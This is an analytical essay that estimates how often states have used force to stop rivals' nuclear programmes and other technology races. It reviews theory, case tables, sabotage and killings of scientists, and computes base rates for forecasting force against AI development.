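In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe divide a nuclear programme into two stages. The potential attacker would strike at once if it knew that the rival had reached the second, but it only occasionally learns which stage the programme is in. Suppose the rival has a 20% chance of completing each stage in any year. After five years without news, the attacker should put the chance that the programme is in the second stage at 50%, and after ten years at 67%. A government whose threshold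 for attack was 50% would therefore strike after five years with no new evidence, and in half of such cases the programme would still be in its first stage.

Better monitoring generally makes mistaken wars less likely, but it can either reduce or increase the spread of weapons. It helps the attacker catch more programmes in the second stage, but it also reassures the attacker when a programme is still in the first stage. The attacker then waits longer, which gives the rival more time to finish.

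The historical evidence broadly fits this account of timing. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017), a Chicago Policy Review summary of research by Bas and Coe, reports that states attacked in about 6% of peacetime cases when a rival's nuclear program seemed less than four years from success, against 1.9% when success seemed further off. States were also more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed less than four years away. The summary mentions 219 cases but doesn't give the number of attacks. Attacks are rare, so a few more or fewer could change the percentages considerably.

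The data also required some judgement. Bas and Coe relied mostly on American intelligence estimates, even when another country was the likely attacker. They excluded two American and British attacks on Iraq in the 1990s because the aim was punishment. They also counted the United States or Israel as seriously considering attacks on Libya and Iran in the early 2000s, without declassified records to confirm it. They report that reversing their changes to the data did not alter the overall results.

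Timing also affects the chances of a peaceful deal. In later work, Bas and Coe argue that a state will give up its programme in a deal only if damaging conflict would otherwise follow. Deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. Late deals have to be more generous, so a state that expects one may refuse an early offer and keep building.

### Fear of a later war

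In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. It does not expect its stronger rival to attack, because a state whose position keeps improving has no need to. The political scientist Jack Levy had argued in 1987 that fear of a future war is also a powerful motive for preventive attack. Bas and Coe (2012) show how this can be rational. In their model, either side can get a new weapon first, and whoever has it may attack to keep the other from catching up. If war is likely later, peace today is worth less, so a state that expects to fall behind may fight before anyone has the weapon.

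The incentive to attack early requires both sides to know roughly what the weapon will do. Most new technologies have modest effects on the balance of power, so governments that cannot foresee the effects of the next one have little reason to fight over it in advance. The incentive is stronger when they have seen the weapon used elsewhere, as Israel and Egypt had with nuclear weapons before their war in 1967.

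### Objections

Every quantity in these formulas is a leader's belief, and leaders can be badly wrong. Israel attacked Iran in 2025, a few months after American intelligence had reported that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, according to The Cipher Brief. An analyst can account for this by using the attacker's estimates instead of the true values. But those estimates are hard to know before a government acts and easy to infer from whatever it then does, so the theory is better at explaining wars than predicting them.

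Accurate beliefs would not always prevent war either. Powell's example is Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of Hitler's aims.

Domestic politics also affects whether a state attacks. Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning would improve its chances of staying in power. The faction is most tempted when victory is likely, the war would do little damage and holding office is very valuable. The first two conditions fit a weak target much better than a nuclear-armed one. Domestic politics can also restrain a leader who expects voters to punish a war with heavy losses, so it could raise or lower the overall rate of attack.

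George Quester and Scott Silverstone argue that moral norms kept the United States from attacking the Soviet Union in the 1940s. The country was poorly prepared for such a war, but it could have rearmed. In their view, American leaders doubted that the public would support an unprovoked attack that killed millions of civilians. In the rule of thumb, such norms count as part of the cost of war. Bas and Coe reply that a government that expected to have several more years would have put off rearming even without moral norms, so the lack of preparation does not show that norms were decisive. They concede that they cannot tell from their model which explanation is right.

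Preventive motives seem common, but purely preventive wars are rare. Most proposed examples had other causes too, and historians still dispute how much Israel's nuclear programme contributed to the 1967 war. Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply that it predicts few wars, because threats deter visible programmes, patient attackers sometimes wait too long, and some rivals make deals. But this makes the theory hard to test, since it is about as consistent with peace as with war. Evidence on which programmes governments seriously considered attacking is more useful because it includes cases that ended without a strike. The theory can help rank rivalries by danger, but a yearly rate of attack has to come from counting cases.

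## How often states have attacked nuclear programmes

Forecasters usually take their base rates for the use of force against AI development from nuclear history, because governments have been trying to stop rivals' nuclear programmes since 1942 and scholars have listed the cases. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) lists the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear sites in a country without nuclear weapons.

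In their data, an attack is a government-approved use of force against facilities related to a nuclear weapons programme, intended to delay the bomb. A state seriously considered an attack if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised a strike that never went ahead, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private. Newspaper columns and speeches by ordinary legislators don't count.

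States carried out 16 raids on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007, most of them within a few wars. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) finds three "discriminate" attacks: the two Israeli strikes and the Allied attacks on a plant in occupied Norway. A forecaster who treated the 16 raids as independent events would start from a yearly rate about eight times the peacetime one.

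### Attacks so far

The table groups the attacks by war or campaign. It lists wartime attacks first, then two strikes on Iraq that are hard to class as either wartime or peacetime, then peacetime attacks.

| When | Attacker | Target | Setting | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | Heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway | Second World War | Delay a German bomb |
| September 1980 | Iran | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Iran-Iraq War | Unclear |
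| 1984–87 | Iraq | Bushehr reactor, Iran | Iran-Iraq War | Unclear |
| 1991 | United States | Many Iraqi nuclear sites | Gulf War | Destroy them during a wider war |
| January 1993 | United States | Uranium enrichment plant, Iraq | Dispute over inspections | Punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors |
| December 1998 | United States and Britain | Machine-tool plant, Iraq, among many other targets | Dispute over inspections | Degrade Iraq's weapons of mass destruction |
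| June 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Peace | Prevent an Iraqi bomb |
| September 2007 | Israel | Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | Peace | Prevent a Syrian bomb |
| June 2025 | Israel, then the United States | Enrichment plants, other nuclear sites and scientists, Iran | Peace | Prevent an Iranian bomb |
| From 28 February 2026 | United States and Israel | Remaining nuclear sites, leaders, missiles and navy, Iran | Peace | Prevent an Iranian bomb, destroy Iran's forces and change its government |

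The wartime cases are weak evidence on whether a weapons programme will lead a rival to start a war. The attacks on Norway's heavy-water plant were plainly meant to stop a German bomb, but Britain was already fighting Germany. British commandos failed to destroy the plant in 1942, bombers set its production back by a few months in 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying its heavy water in 1944. During the Iran-Iraq War, Iran's jets hit Osirak on the way home from another raid, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, and Iraq bombed Bushehr as part of a campaign against economic targets. Rodman, in The Times of Israel, counts six or seven raids on Bushehr and considers the motive unclear. In 1991 the United States was fighting over Kuwait and would almost certainly have done so even if Iraq had had no nuclear sites.

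Israel's two early peacetime raids, on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007, each destroyed a single reactor that had not yet been fuelled. The BESA Center's *Israel’s Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025), by a former Israeli intelligence analyst, attributes the timing of the Osirak raid partly to the risk of fallout from a later strike. That raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Neither Iraq nor Syria retaliated. Israel publicly defended the 1981 raid but at first kept silent about the 2007 one. A forecasting question that required an explicit motive, as the Metaculus question on AI does, would not have counted the 2007 raid until Israel admitted it.

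The table omits the 2003 invasion of Iraq because Iraq had no active nuclear programme to attack. But Horschig points out in *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* that American leaders presented the war as counter-proliferation, so it belongs in any estimate of how often states go to war over a rival's supposed weapons programme.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, arms production, scientists and officials. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Strikes Iran* reports that Israeli intelligence believed Iran had enough fissile material for 15 bombs and was secretly working on a weapon. Iran responded by firing 500 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones, according to the Center for Israel Education. The United States joined on 21 June, attacking the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. A ceasefire took effect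 11 days after the first Israeli strikes.

The United States hit three sites, all of which Iran had declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that the agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, said during the fighting that it "did not have proof" of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. Osirak was also under IAEA inspection in 1981. In both cases the attackers acted on what they thought the target might do with its technology, and inspections did not reassure them.

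The second campaign began on 28 February 2026, two days after a third round of talks between the United States and Iran. President Trump announced four military aims: to prevent an Iranian nuclear weapon, destroy Iran's missiles, weaken its proxies and annihilate its navy. He also called on Iranians to overthrow their government. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran’s Nuclear Program*, written as the war began, notes that the 2025 strikes had left few high-value nuclear targets. The 2025 campaign was a fairly pure counter-proliferation strike, an attack meant to delay or end another state's weapons programme. The 2026 war also had other aims, and Iran's missiles and proxies might have been reason enough for it.

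These attacks also test an earlier forecast. In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran less likely than media coverage implied, mainly because Iran had never fought a war with Israel or the United States. No attack came until June 2025, 13 years later. By then, Israel and Iran had struck each other's territory directly, in April and October 2024. Israel had also crippled the Iranian proxies Hamas and Hezbollah and destroyed air defences around Tehran and key nuclear sites, according to Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*. An attack had become less risky for Israel, and Iran's programme had become more alarming. A forecaster in 2012 could not have predicted either change from the historical average.

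Iran's progress towards a bomb did not protect it. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that Iranian leaders came to think that openly using the programme as a threat could invite an attack, so they advanced their weapons work quietly while trying to lower tensions. From 2023 to 2025, Iran's nuclear capability grew while its security declined. This fits the theory that a state is in most danger shortly before it gets the weapon, although one country over two years is weak evidence.

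### Attacks that governments considered and dropped

Governments have planned or proposed many more attacks than they have carried out. In ten rivalries from Fuhrmann's survey, people in one state pressed for an attack on the other's nuclear sites, but the state did not attack. The last column gives the target's position at the time.

| State that held back | Target | When | Target nuclear-armed or a great power? |
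|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Soviet Union | Late 1940s and 1950s | Yes |
| United States | China | 1961–64 | Great power, not yet armed |
| Egypt | Israel | 1967 | No |
| Soviet Union | China | 1969 | Yes |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | No |
| Libya | Israel | 1981 | Nuclear-armed |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | No |
| Pakistan | India | 1984 | Not yet, though India had tested a device in 1974 |
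| South Korea | North Korea | 1991 | No |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | No |

The Soviet entry is the most doubtful because the Americans who called for a strike may not have been senior enough to meet Fuhrmann and Kreps's definition. Scholars also disagree about whether the United States held back because of moral norms or because it believed a Soviet bomb was still years away.

American deliberations over China went much further. President Kennedy's options included attacking Chinese facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland. Officials decided that the military consequences would be too serious, but a change of president also seems to have mattered. The political scientist Rachel Whitlark, whose archival work is described in a review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2018), traces Kennedy's interest in force to his deep pessimism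 about the spread of nuclear weapons. President Johnson was more optimistic, and the options were no longer under consideration by the eve of China's first test in October 1964. The programme and the rivalry were the same under both presidents, so a model based only on those factors would have missed the difference.

The Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites during a border conflict in 1969. China had been testing nuclear bombs for five years by then. The Soviet Union did not attack, and the two governments opened border talks that autumn.

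There have been very few attacks on nuclear programmes, and India came closest to adding another. It considered destroying Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in 1982, 1984 and 1986–87, in a joint operation with Israel. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a plan, then called it off at the last minute. Officials feared that "the international community would condemn us". Pakistan considered attacking Indian installations during the 1984 crisis. Fuhrmann thinks a raid on Kahuta could well have led to war between the two countries.

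In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear plants after inspectors found irregularities there. William Perry, then defence secretary, later wrote that officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". They also worried about the consequences of such a war. The crisis ended with a deal under which North Korea temporarily gave up its plutonium programme in exchange for civilian reactors.

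Several would-be attackers could not find a partner. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African enrichment plant. After the Osirak raid, Libya asked Iraq and the Soviet Union to help it attack Israel's Dimona reactor. In 2007 Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush thought the raid would be militarily easy but would cause "severe blowback", and he refused, so Israel bombed the reactor alone.

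### What raises the risk of attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps used statistics to test when states attack, or seriously consider attacking, another state's nuclear programme. They found that the risk rises when the two states have had a violent conflict before, when the target's government is highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policy interests diverge. They attribute all three effects to the attacker's fear of what the target would do with a bomb. Every attack on a non-nuclear state was against a non-democracy, although democracies including Britain, France, India and Australia also built or considered building nuclear weapons.

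The estimate for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95% range of about 0.9 to 4.8. Chance alone would rarely produce an estimate this far from zero, so a history of conflict matters, but the data don't show precisely how much. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figures, according to a replication archive's entry for Fuhrmann and Kreps. That rules out an arithmetical error, but it doesn't test whether the cases were coded correctly or whether a different model would agree.

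Most surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps find that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation makes states less willing to attack. This is hard to reconcile with the case histories, in which American officials worried about the cost of fighting North Korea and Indian officials worried about condemnation. Fuhrmann concedes that many of the costs and obstacles that help explain individual decisions were not significant in the statistical analysis.

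The case histories deserve more weight on this point, because with so few attacks a statistical test will often miss a real effect. The data also exclude targets that already had nuclear weapons, so "retaliation" here means conventional retaliation. Israel accepted the risk of Iranian missiles in 2025, but that is weak evidence of whether it would have accepted the risk of Iranian nuclear weapons.

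The difficulty of destroying a programme also affects whether states attack it. Iraq's programme in 1981 and Syria's in 2007 each depended on one reactor, which a few aircraft could destroy. Iran's sites were dispersed, which Fuhrmann and Kreps expected to make an attack less attractive. Israel still attacked, but it needed a larger operation, with days of bombing and American aircraft to reach Fordow, which is deep underground.

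### What the attacks achieved

States have less reason to copy an attack that worked badly, and one that causes only a short delay may have to be repeated. Fuhrmann and Kreps find that some past attacks hindered the target's nuclear programme. Peacetime raids caused modest delays, and wartime bombing was less effective. In 1991 many American bombs missed, and some Iraqi facilities survived because the United States did not know about them. The attacks that caused the most delay came long before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when an attacker has the weakest legal case for self-defence.

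Scholars still dispute whether the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, the best-known case, delayed an Iraqi bomb. The BESA Center analysis credits the raid with setting back the bomb by decades. France, which had supplied the reactor, also refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme again. Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid backfired. In her account, Iraq had meant to use Osirak to gain know-how, not to make plutonium for weapons, and the attack prompted a far more determined effort to get the bomb. Iraq was on the threshold of success when the Gulf War interrupted that effort in 1991.

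Braut-Hegghammer's argument is stronger. Iraq was close to a bomb ten years after the raid, so the raid had not gained decades. Iraq never got one mainly because of the 1991 war and the inspections that followed. Nobody can establish how fast Iraq would have moved if Israel had left Osirak alone. The strike on Syria was a clearer success, since Syria's programme stopped and it bulldozed the site.

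Braut-Hegghammer expects the results of an attack to depend on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A state that has mastered the whole process, as Iran has, can rebuild faster and may want a bomb more than before.

The evidence from Iran since 2025 is mixed. CSIS found that the June 2025 strikes had decimated enrichment at Fordow and Natanz and destroyed facilities at Isfahan for turning uranium into metal, and that Iran had made no significant effort to restore these sites by February 2026. But Iran still had about 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, and outsiders did not know exactly where it was. According to the BESA Center analysis, the attack caused an appreciable delay but may speed up secret work on a weapon. The United States attacked again after eight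 months, and Trump justified the new war partly by claiming that Iran was trying to rebuild, which suggests that destroying facilities may not remove the attacker's fear.

The fighting has also grown. Iraq and Syria did not retaliate for the first two raids. Iran responded to the third campaign with hundreds of missiles, and the fighting in the fourth reached more than half a dozen countries in the first hours.

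### Sabotage and attacks on scientists

States also interfere with nuclear programmes by means short of open attack. Horschig counts 70 counter-proliferation operations from 1940 to 2023, including limited military strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations. That averages 0.83 a year over 84 years, a period in which the table of attacks lists only two peacetime raids. Fifteen of the 70 came in the early 2020s, more than in all of the 1980s. *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye* (Horschig, 2024) describes a dataset in which assassination is the most common method, followed by airstrikes and sabotage.

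Those totals are rough because many attributions are unproven and some of the operations may have had other aims. Horschig, for example, includes Russian hacking of American nuclear laboratories in 2022, although nobody knows what the hackers wanted. Older covert operations are also more likely to have escaped notice, which would make the recent rise look larger than it was.

Stuxnet, the most famous of the cyberattacks, was a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel. It infected the industrial controllers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and changed the speed of the centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, while showing the operators normal readings. Centrifuges broke, and for a time the staff did not know why. The worm became public in 2010 after it spread to computers elsewhere. Horschig argues that such cyberattacks disrupt programmes temporarily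 but rarely halt them, and that Stuxnet encouraged Iran to press on.

More conventional sabotage followed, with explosions at the Natanz plant in 2020 and another in 2021 that caused a blackout. Singh, a political scientist, writes that Israel is widely believed to have been responsible for the 2021 explosion.

States have targeted nuclear scientists for as long as they have attacked nuclear facilities. In the Georgia Tech article, two political scientists identify nearly 100 instances from 1944 to 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries, the United States, Israel, Britain and the Soviet Union, targeted scientists from nine national nuclear programmes. The total covers more than killings, since the early cases include the Allied and Soviet race to capture German physicists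 at the end of the Second World War.

In Iran, attackers killed ten scientists between 2007 and early 2025. The best known was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, widely regarded as the architect of the country's nuclear weapons work, who was shot dead with a remote-controlled machine gun in 2020. In June 2025 Israel stopped acting in secret. It killed nine scientists on the first day of its campaign and at least 14 in the whole campaign, and claimed responsibility at once. Its analysts had listed about 100 important Iranian nuclear scientists and picked about a dozen as priorities, according to the Jewish Virtual Library.

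Killing scientists may slow a programme but is unlikely to end one, according to the Georgia Tech article. Thousands more may work in Iran's programme, and public anger over the deaths can strengthen support for it. States have repeatedly chosen deniable operations over air raids, which keeps the rate of open attacks down. But in Iran, more than a decade of sabotage and killings ended in open attack, so covert action may delay a strike rather than prevent it.

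### From cases to yearly rates

The two campaigns against Iran bring the total to four peacetime attacks in the 86 years from 1941 to 2026, or 0.047 a year. Adding the three wars in which states attacked nuclear sites (the Second World War, the Iran-Iraq War and the Gulf War) gives seven events, or 0.081 a year. A forecaster at the end of 2000 would have counted one peacetime attack in 60 years, or 0.017 a year. There were three in the next 26 years, or 0.115 a year.

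These are rates for the whole world. Calculating a rate per programme requires a list of programmes, and historians disagree about when several began and whether some were meant to produce weapons. A workable list has 20: those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, North Korea, Germany, Iraq, Iran, Libya, Syria, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil and Yugoslavia. States attacked four of the 20 programmes, or 20%, before they had produced a bomb: those of Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran. The share is 15% if we exclude the attacks on Germany's programme, which came only from states already at war with it.

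Longer programmes have more chances to be attacked, so the rate here is per programme-year. The total is roughly 300 programme-years, counting each programme from its start, or from 1941 if it started earlier, until the state got the bomb or gave up, and counting Iran's until 2026. With four peacetime attacks, the rate is about 0.013 per programme-year. Stricter or looser dates could put the total between 200 and 400, and the rate between 0.01 and 0.02.

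The formula for turning a yearly rate into a probability then gives the following chances, counting from 5 December 2026:

| What the forecaster counts | Events | Exposure | Yearly rate | By 1 January 2030 | By 1 January 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime attacks on any programme, 1941–2000 | 1 | 60 years | 0.017 | 5% | 13% |
| Peacetime attacks on any programme, 1941–2026 | 4 | 86 years | 0.047 | 13% | 31% |
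| Wars and peacetime attacks, any programme, 1941–2026 | 7 | 86 years | 0.081 | 22% | 48% |
| Peacetime attacks on any programme, 2001–2026 | 3 | 26 years | 0.115 | 30% | 61% |
| Peacetime attacks on one typical programme | 4 | About 300 programme-years | 0.013 | 4% | 10% |

The estimates for 2030 range from 4% to 30%. Much of the gap between the bottom row and the others arises because the bottom row covers one programme instead of all of them, and an average of three or four were active at any time. The rest comes from the choice of period and whether wars count.

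Small choices about how to count cases also change the figures. The two campaigns against Iran arose from the same dispute, so they could reasonably be counted as one event, which would cut the second row to 10% and 25%. Adding the strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 and the invasion of 2003 would raise it to 22% and 48%. The rate since 2001 is the most sensitive to these choices because two of its three events are the campaigns against Iran.

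In Bas and Coe's data, states attacked about three times as often when a programme seemed close to success. Forecasters worry about programmes at that stage more than about typical ones.

The rate is much higher among rivalries in which a government seriously considered an attack. Of 13 such rivalries, three (23%) led to a peacetime attack: Israel with Iraq, Israel with Syria, and Israel and the United States with Iran. Counting India's three rounds of planning separately lowers the rate to 20%. Both figures are probably too high, because air raids are hard to hide, while cabinet discussions may stay secret for decades or permanently. Neither is a yearly rate. To use the 23%, a forecaster must first estimate the chance that a government will seriously consider an attack.

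The Metaculus question also counts threats, for which there is no comparable rate. Horschig writes that only Israel has explicitly threatened a counter-proliferation attack since 1940. Egypt's President Nasser said several times in the 1960s that Egypt would attack Israeli nuclear facilities, but Horschig dismisses those warnings as empty. A forecasting site might well have counted them as threats because they came from a head of state. By that looser standard, threats are probably more common than attacks.

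### Nuclear-armed and great-power targets

None of the four peacetime attacks targeted a nuclear-armed state or a great power. Israel took part in all four and the United States in two, and every target was much weaker than its attackers. The Allies did attack the heavy-water supply of a great power, Germany, but they were already fighting it in a total war.

Nuclear-armed states have been attacked in other ways. Iraq launched Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the Gulf War and missed by a wide margin. The BESA Center analysis lists Dimona among the targets of Iran's retaliation in June 2025. Both attacks came during wars, and neither was likely to disarm Israel. Covert interference is less rare. Horschig writes that the United States has allegedly disrupted North Korean missile tests, but thinks airstrikes on nuclear installations in nuclear-armed countries are unlikely because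 of the danger of escalation.

Nuclear-armed states have had the bomb for a combined total of more than 500 years since 1945, with no peacetime strike on their nuclear sites. The Jeffreys rule, which adds half an event to the count, gives a rate of at most 0.001 a year for one such state, or a chance of about 0.3% by 1 January 2030 and 0.8% by 1 January 2035. That is probably too low for a tense rivalry, because most of the 500 years belong to countries such as Britain and France, whose nuclear sites hardly anyone thought of bombing.

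The alternative is to count only the thirteen rivalries in which someone pressed for a strike. In four of them, the target was nuclear-armed or a great power: the United States against the Soviet Union and against China, the Soviet Union against China, and Libya against Israel. None of these four led to a strike, while three of the other nine did. The Jeffreys rule, which adds half a strike and half a decision to hold back to the count, gives an estimated strike rate of 10% for the four. But four cases are too few to rule out a much higher rate. Even if half of all such deliberations ended in a strike, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in four.

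The contrast with weaker targets could also be due to chance. If the target's strength made no difference, all three attacks would still fall among the nine weaker targets 29% of the time. Other research supports the contrast, however. *Replication Data for: Unfair fights*, which accompanies a study of nascent nuclear programmes, reports that preventive conflict is more likely when the two sides start out very unequal, and that a rising state close to parity is not at particular risk. Together with the damage nuclear retaliation would cause, this is a better reason to expect restraint between great powers than the four cases in which nobody attacked.

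## How often other arms and technology races led to force

Nuclear programmes may be too narrow a reference class. Few technologies frighten other governments as much as nuclear weapons do, so the nuclear record could overstate how often states attack to slow a rival's progress. States have also competed over battleships, rockets, spacecraft and computers, and political scientists have counted how often arms races and shifts in power ended in war. The rate ranges from about zero to 75%, depending on the reference class.

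### The Anglo-German naval race

In the 1890s Germany began building a navy to rival Britain's. Admiral John Fisher became Britain's first sea lord, the professional head of its navy, in October 1904, and proposed destroying the German ships in harbour while the fleet was still weak. In *Memories*, Fisher (1919) recalls urging King Edward VII to "Copenhagen" the German fleet at Kiel, a reference to British attacks on the Danish capital in 1801 and 1807. The second attack kept neutral Denmark's fleet out of French hands. By Fisher's count, Britain had seven dreadnoughts (a new and much more powerful type of battleship) ready to fight in early 1908, and Germany had none. He lamented that Britain had no Pitt or Bismarck to give the order, and Britain did not adopt the proposal.

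It is unclear how serious Fisher was. He had already raised the idea in late 1904, and Lord Selborne, the minister for the navy, told the prime minister that Fisher meant it. But *Sir John Fisher and the policy of strategic deterrence, 1904-1908* (Dunley, 2015) finds no sign in the navy's records that anyone studied such an attack. Dunley argues that Fisher wanted rumours of it to reach Berlin and deter Germany from war. That would explain why Fisher, who was famous for his secrecy, repeated the story to a journalist he had only recently met.

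The rumours reached Berlin, and that winter the Kaiser prepared for a possible British attack in the spring. He ordered the army to set troops aside to seize Denmark and keep British ships out of the Baltic. In February 1905 Arthur Lee, a junior navy minister, said in a speech that the navy would "get its blow in first" in a war. The speech attracted little interest in Britain but alarmed the Kaiser. Germany kept building ships throughout this period. Lee's speech probably would not count as a threat under the Metaculus rules for AI, because he was too junior and was talking about a hypothetical war. Fisher's remarks to the king probably would not count either, because they were private. Two countries can therefore spend years worrying about a surprise attack without anything happening that would count under a forecasting site's rules.

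Britain also feared a surprise attack. Winston Churchill, who ran the navy ministry from 1911, worried that Germany would strike the British fleet at its peacetime bases, according to the International Churchill Society (2015).

Britain went to war with Germany in 1914 because Germany threatened to crush France and dominate Europe, not to stop German shipbuilding. The naval race had contributed by pushing Britain towards France and Russia, according to the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, a set of historical summaries that accompanies a book by the political scientist Graham Allison. Britain responded differently to the growth of the American navy, which had similar ships but was much farther away. American naval tonnage nearly tripled between 1900 and 1910, and Britain gave way in one dispute after another in the Americas.

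Preventive motives mattered more in the land arms race. Russia announced a large expansion of its army in 1913, and Germany expected to be outnumbered three to one by 1917. French investment in Russian railways had also cut Russia's mobilisation time to two weeks, when German plans assumed six. Many German leaders wanted a war while they could still win it. The crisis of 1914 had other causes, including an assassination and Germany's fear of losing its only ally, but one great power did attack another partly because of the other's military programme. No great power has attacked another over nuclear weapons.

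### Rockets and spacecraft

On the night of 17–18 August 1943, Britain sent 597 aircraft to bomb Peenemünde, where Germany was developing the V-1 and V-2 missiles, according to the RAF Museum's *Vertical reconnaissance photograph of bomb damage to Peenemunde, August 1943*. Britain was trying to kill researchers as well as destroy their equipment. Its targets were the factory, the research centre and the living quarters of the scientific and technical staff, according to the Military Intelligence Museum's *1943 Operation Hydra*.

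Accounts of the raid's results differ widely. In an account on The National Archives website, the officer who directed the bombers over the target put the delay at six months and the deaths among scientific workers at 250. *Operation Hydra*, a recollection by the child of a Peenemünde scientist, gives two months and two dead scientists. Defense Media Network gives a delay of about six weeks and two important people killed, and adds that Germany then dispersed its production. The lower figures are more believable because they roughly agree, while the higher ones come from a man who led the raid.

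Britain bombed the German research site at Peenemünde because of the technology being developed there, but the two countries had already been at war for nearly four years. The raid is good evidence that a state at war will bomb research it fears, but it provides no evidence that such fears start wars.

Israel used covert force against a weaker rival's rocket program in peacetime. In 1962, its agents sent letter bombs to German scientists who were building missiles for Egypt.

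The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build long-range missiles from the 1950s, but neither attacked the other's factories or test sites. They came closest to fighting in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers considered air strikes and an invasion, and Kennedy ordered the navy to stop ships carrying weapons to the island. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy objected mainly to the missiles' location, since the United States tolerated missiles on Soviet soil. But a 1957 forecasting question on whether the missile race would lead to an act or threat of force within ten years might well have resolved yes because of the crisis.

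The space race was more peaceful. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an online essay, describes it as largely a series of attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union to outdo each other's achievements. They were competing mostly for prestige, which neither could have won by attacking the other's launch sites. There is no well-known case of either government seriously considering an attack on the other's space programme. Both developed anti-satellite weapons, but neither destroyed any of the other's satellites.

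### The strike on al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa 13 days earlier, killing more than 200 people. The US government linked the plant to al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, and to the nerve agent VX, largely because a soil sample from the site seemed to contain a chemical used to make VX. Nobody has produced convincing evidence that the plant made anything except medicine.

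Fear of a weapons technology partly motivated this attack, but the United States almost certainly would not have attacked without the embassy bombings. Sudan was also far too weak to be a rival, so the case is most like the strikes on weak states' nuclear programmes. The weapons programme probably did not exist, and theories of preventive war predict such mistaken attacks.

The cases of al-Shifa and Peenemünde can't show how often states attack such sites. Both are famous because a state attacked them, and there is no agreed list of the rocket centres and suspected chemical plants that nobody attacked.

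### Computers and semiconductors

Like AI, computers and chips are general-purpose technologies, used in most industries as well as in weapons. From about 1950 the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced equipment to the Soviet bloc, and the Soviet Union copied or stole Western designs. In the early 1980s the CIA slipped flawed chips and software to Soviet buyers, according to a White House official's later account. Japan overtook the United States in memory chips in the same decade, and the American government responded with a trade agreement and then, in 1987, 100% tariffs on some Japanese electronics. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China.

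There is no public record of a government in any of these rivalries seriously considering an armed attack to stop its rival's progress. Some American strategists have proposed destroying Taiwan's chip factories if China invades, but that would happen in a war that had already begun for other reasons.

The theory of preventive war helps explain this restraint. Computers changed the balance of power over decades, and in Powell's model neither side has a reason to fight when power shifts in small steps. Governments also had less drastic options, such as export controls and tariffs. Japan was an American ally, so its rise in the chip industry was never likely to lead to war.

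| Case | Did a government consider force? | Did it use force? | Was the technology the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-German naval race | Britain's top admiral proposed it, but ministers did not take it up | Not before the war of 1914 | Only a contributing cause of the war |
| German rockets, 1943 | Yes | Yes, in wartime | Yes for the raid, no for the war |
| US-Soviet missile race | Yes, over Cuba | Yes, a naval blockade | Partly, but location mattered more |
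| US-Soviet space race | No public record | No | Does not apply |
| Al-Shifa, 1998 | Yes | Yes | Partly, but terrorism mattered more |
| Computers and chips | No public record | No, apart from sabotage | Does not apply |

### Statistical studies of arms races

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace tested whether arms races make war more likely, using 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute he multiplied the two sides' rates of military growth, so the result was high only if both had been arming quickly at the same time. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 (82%) became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4%).

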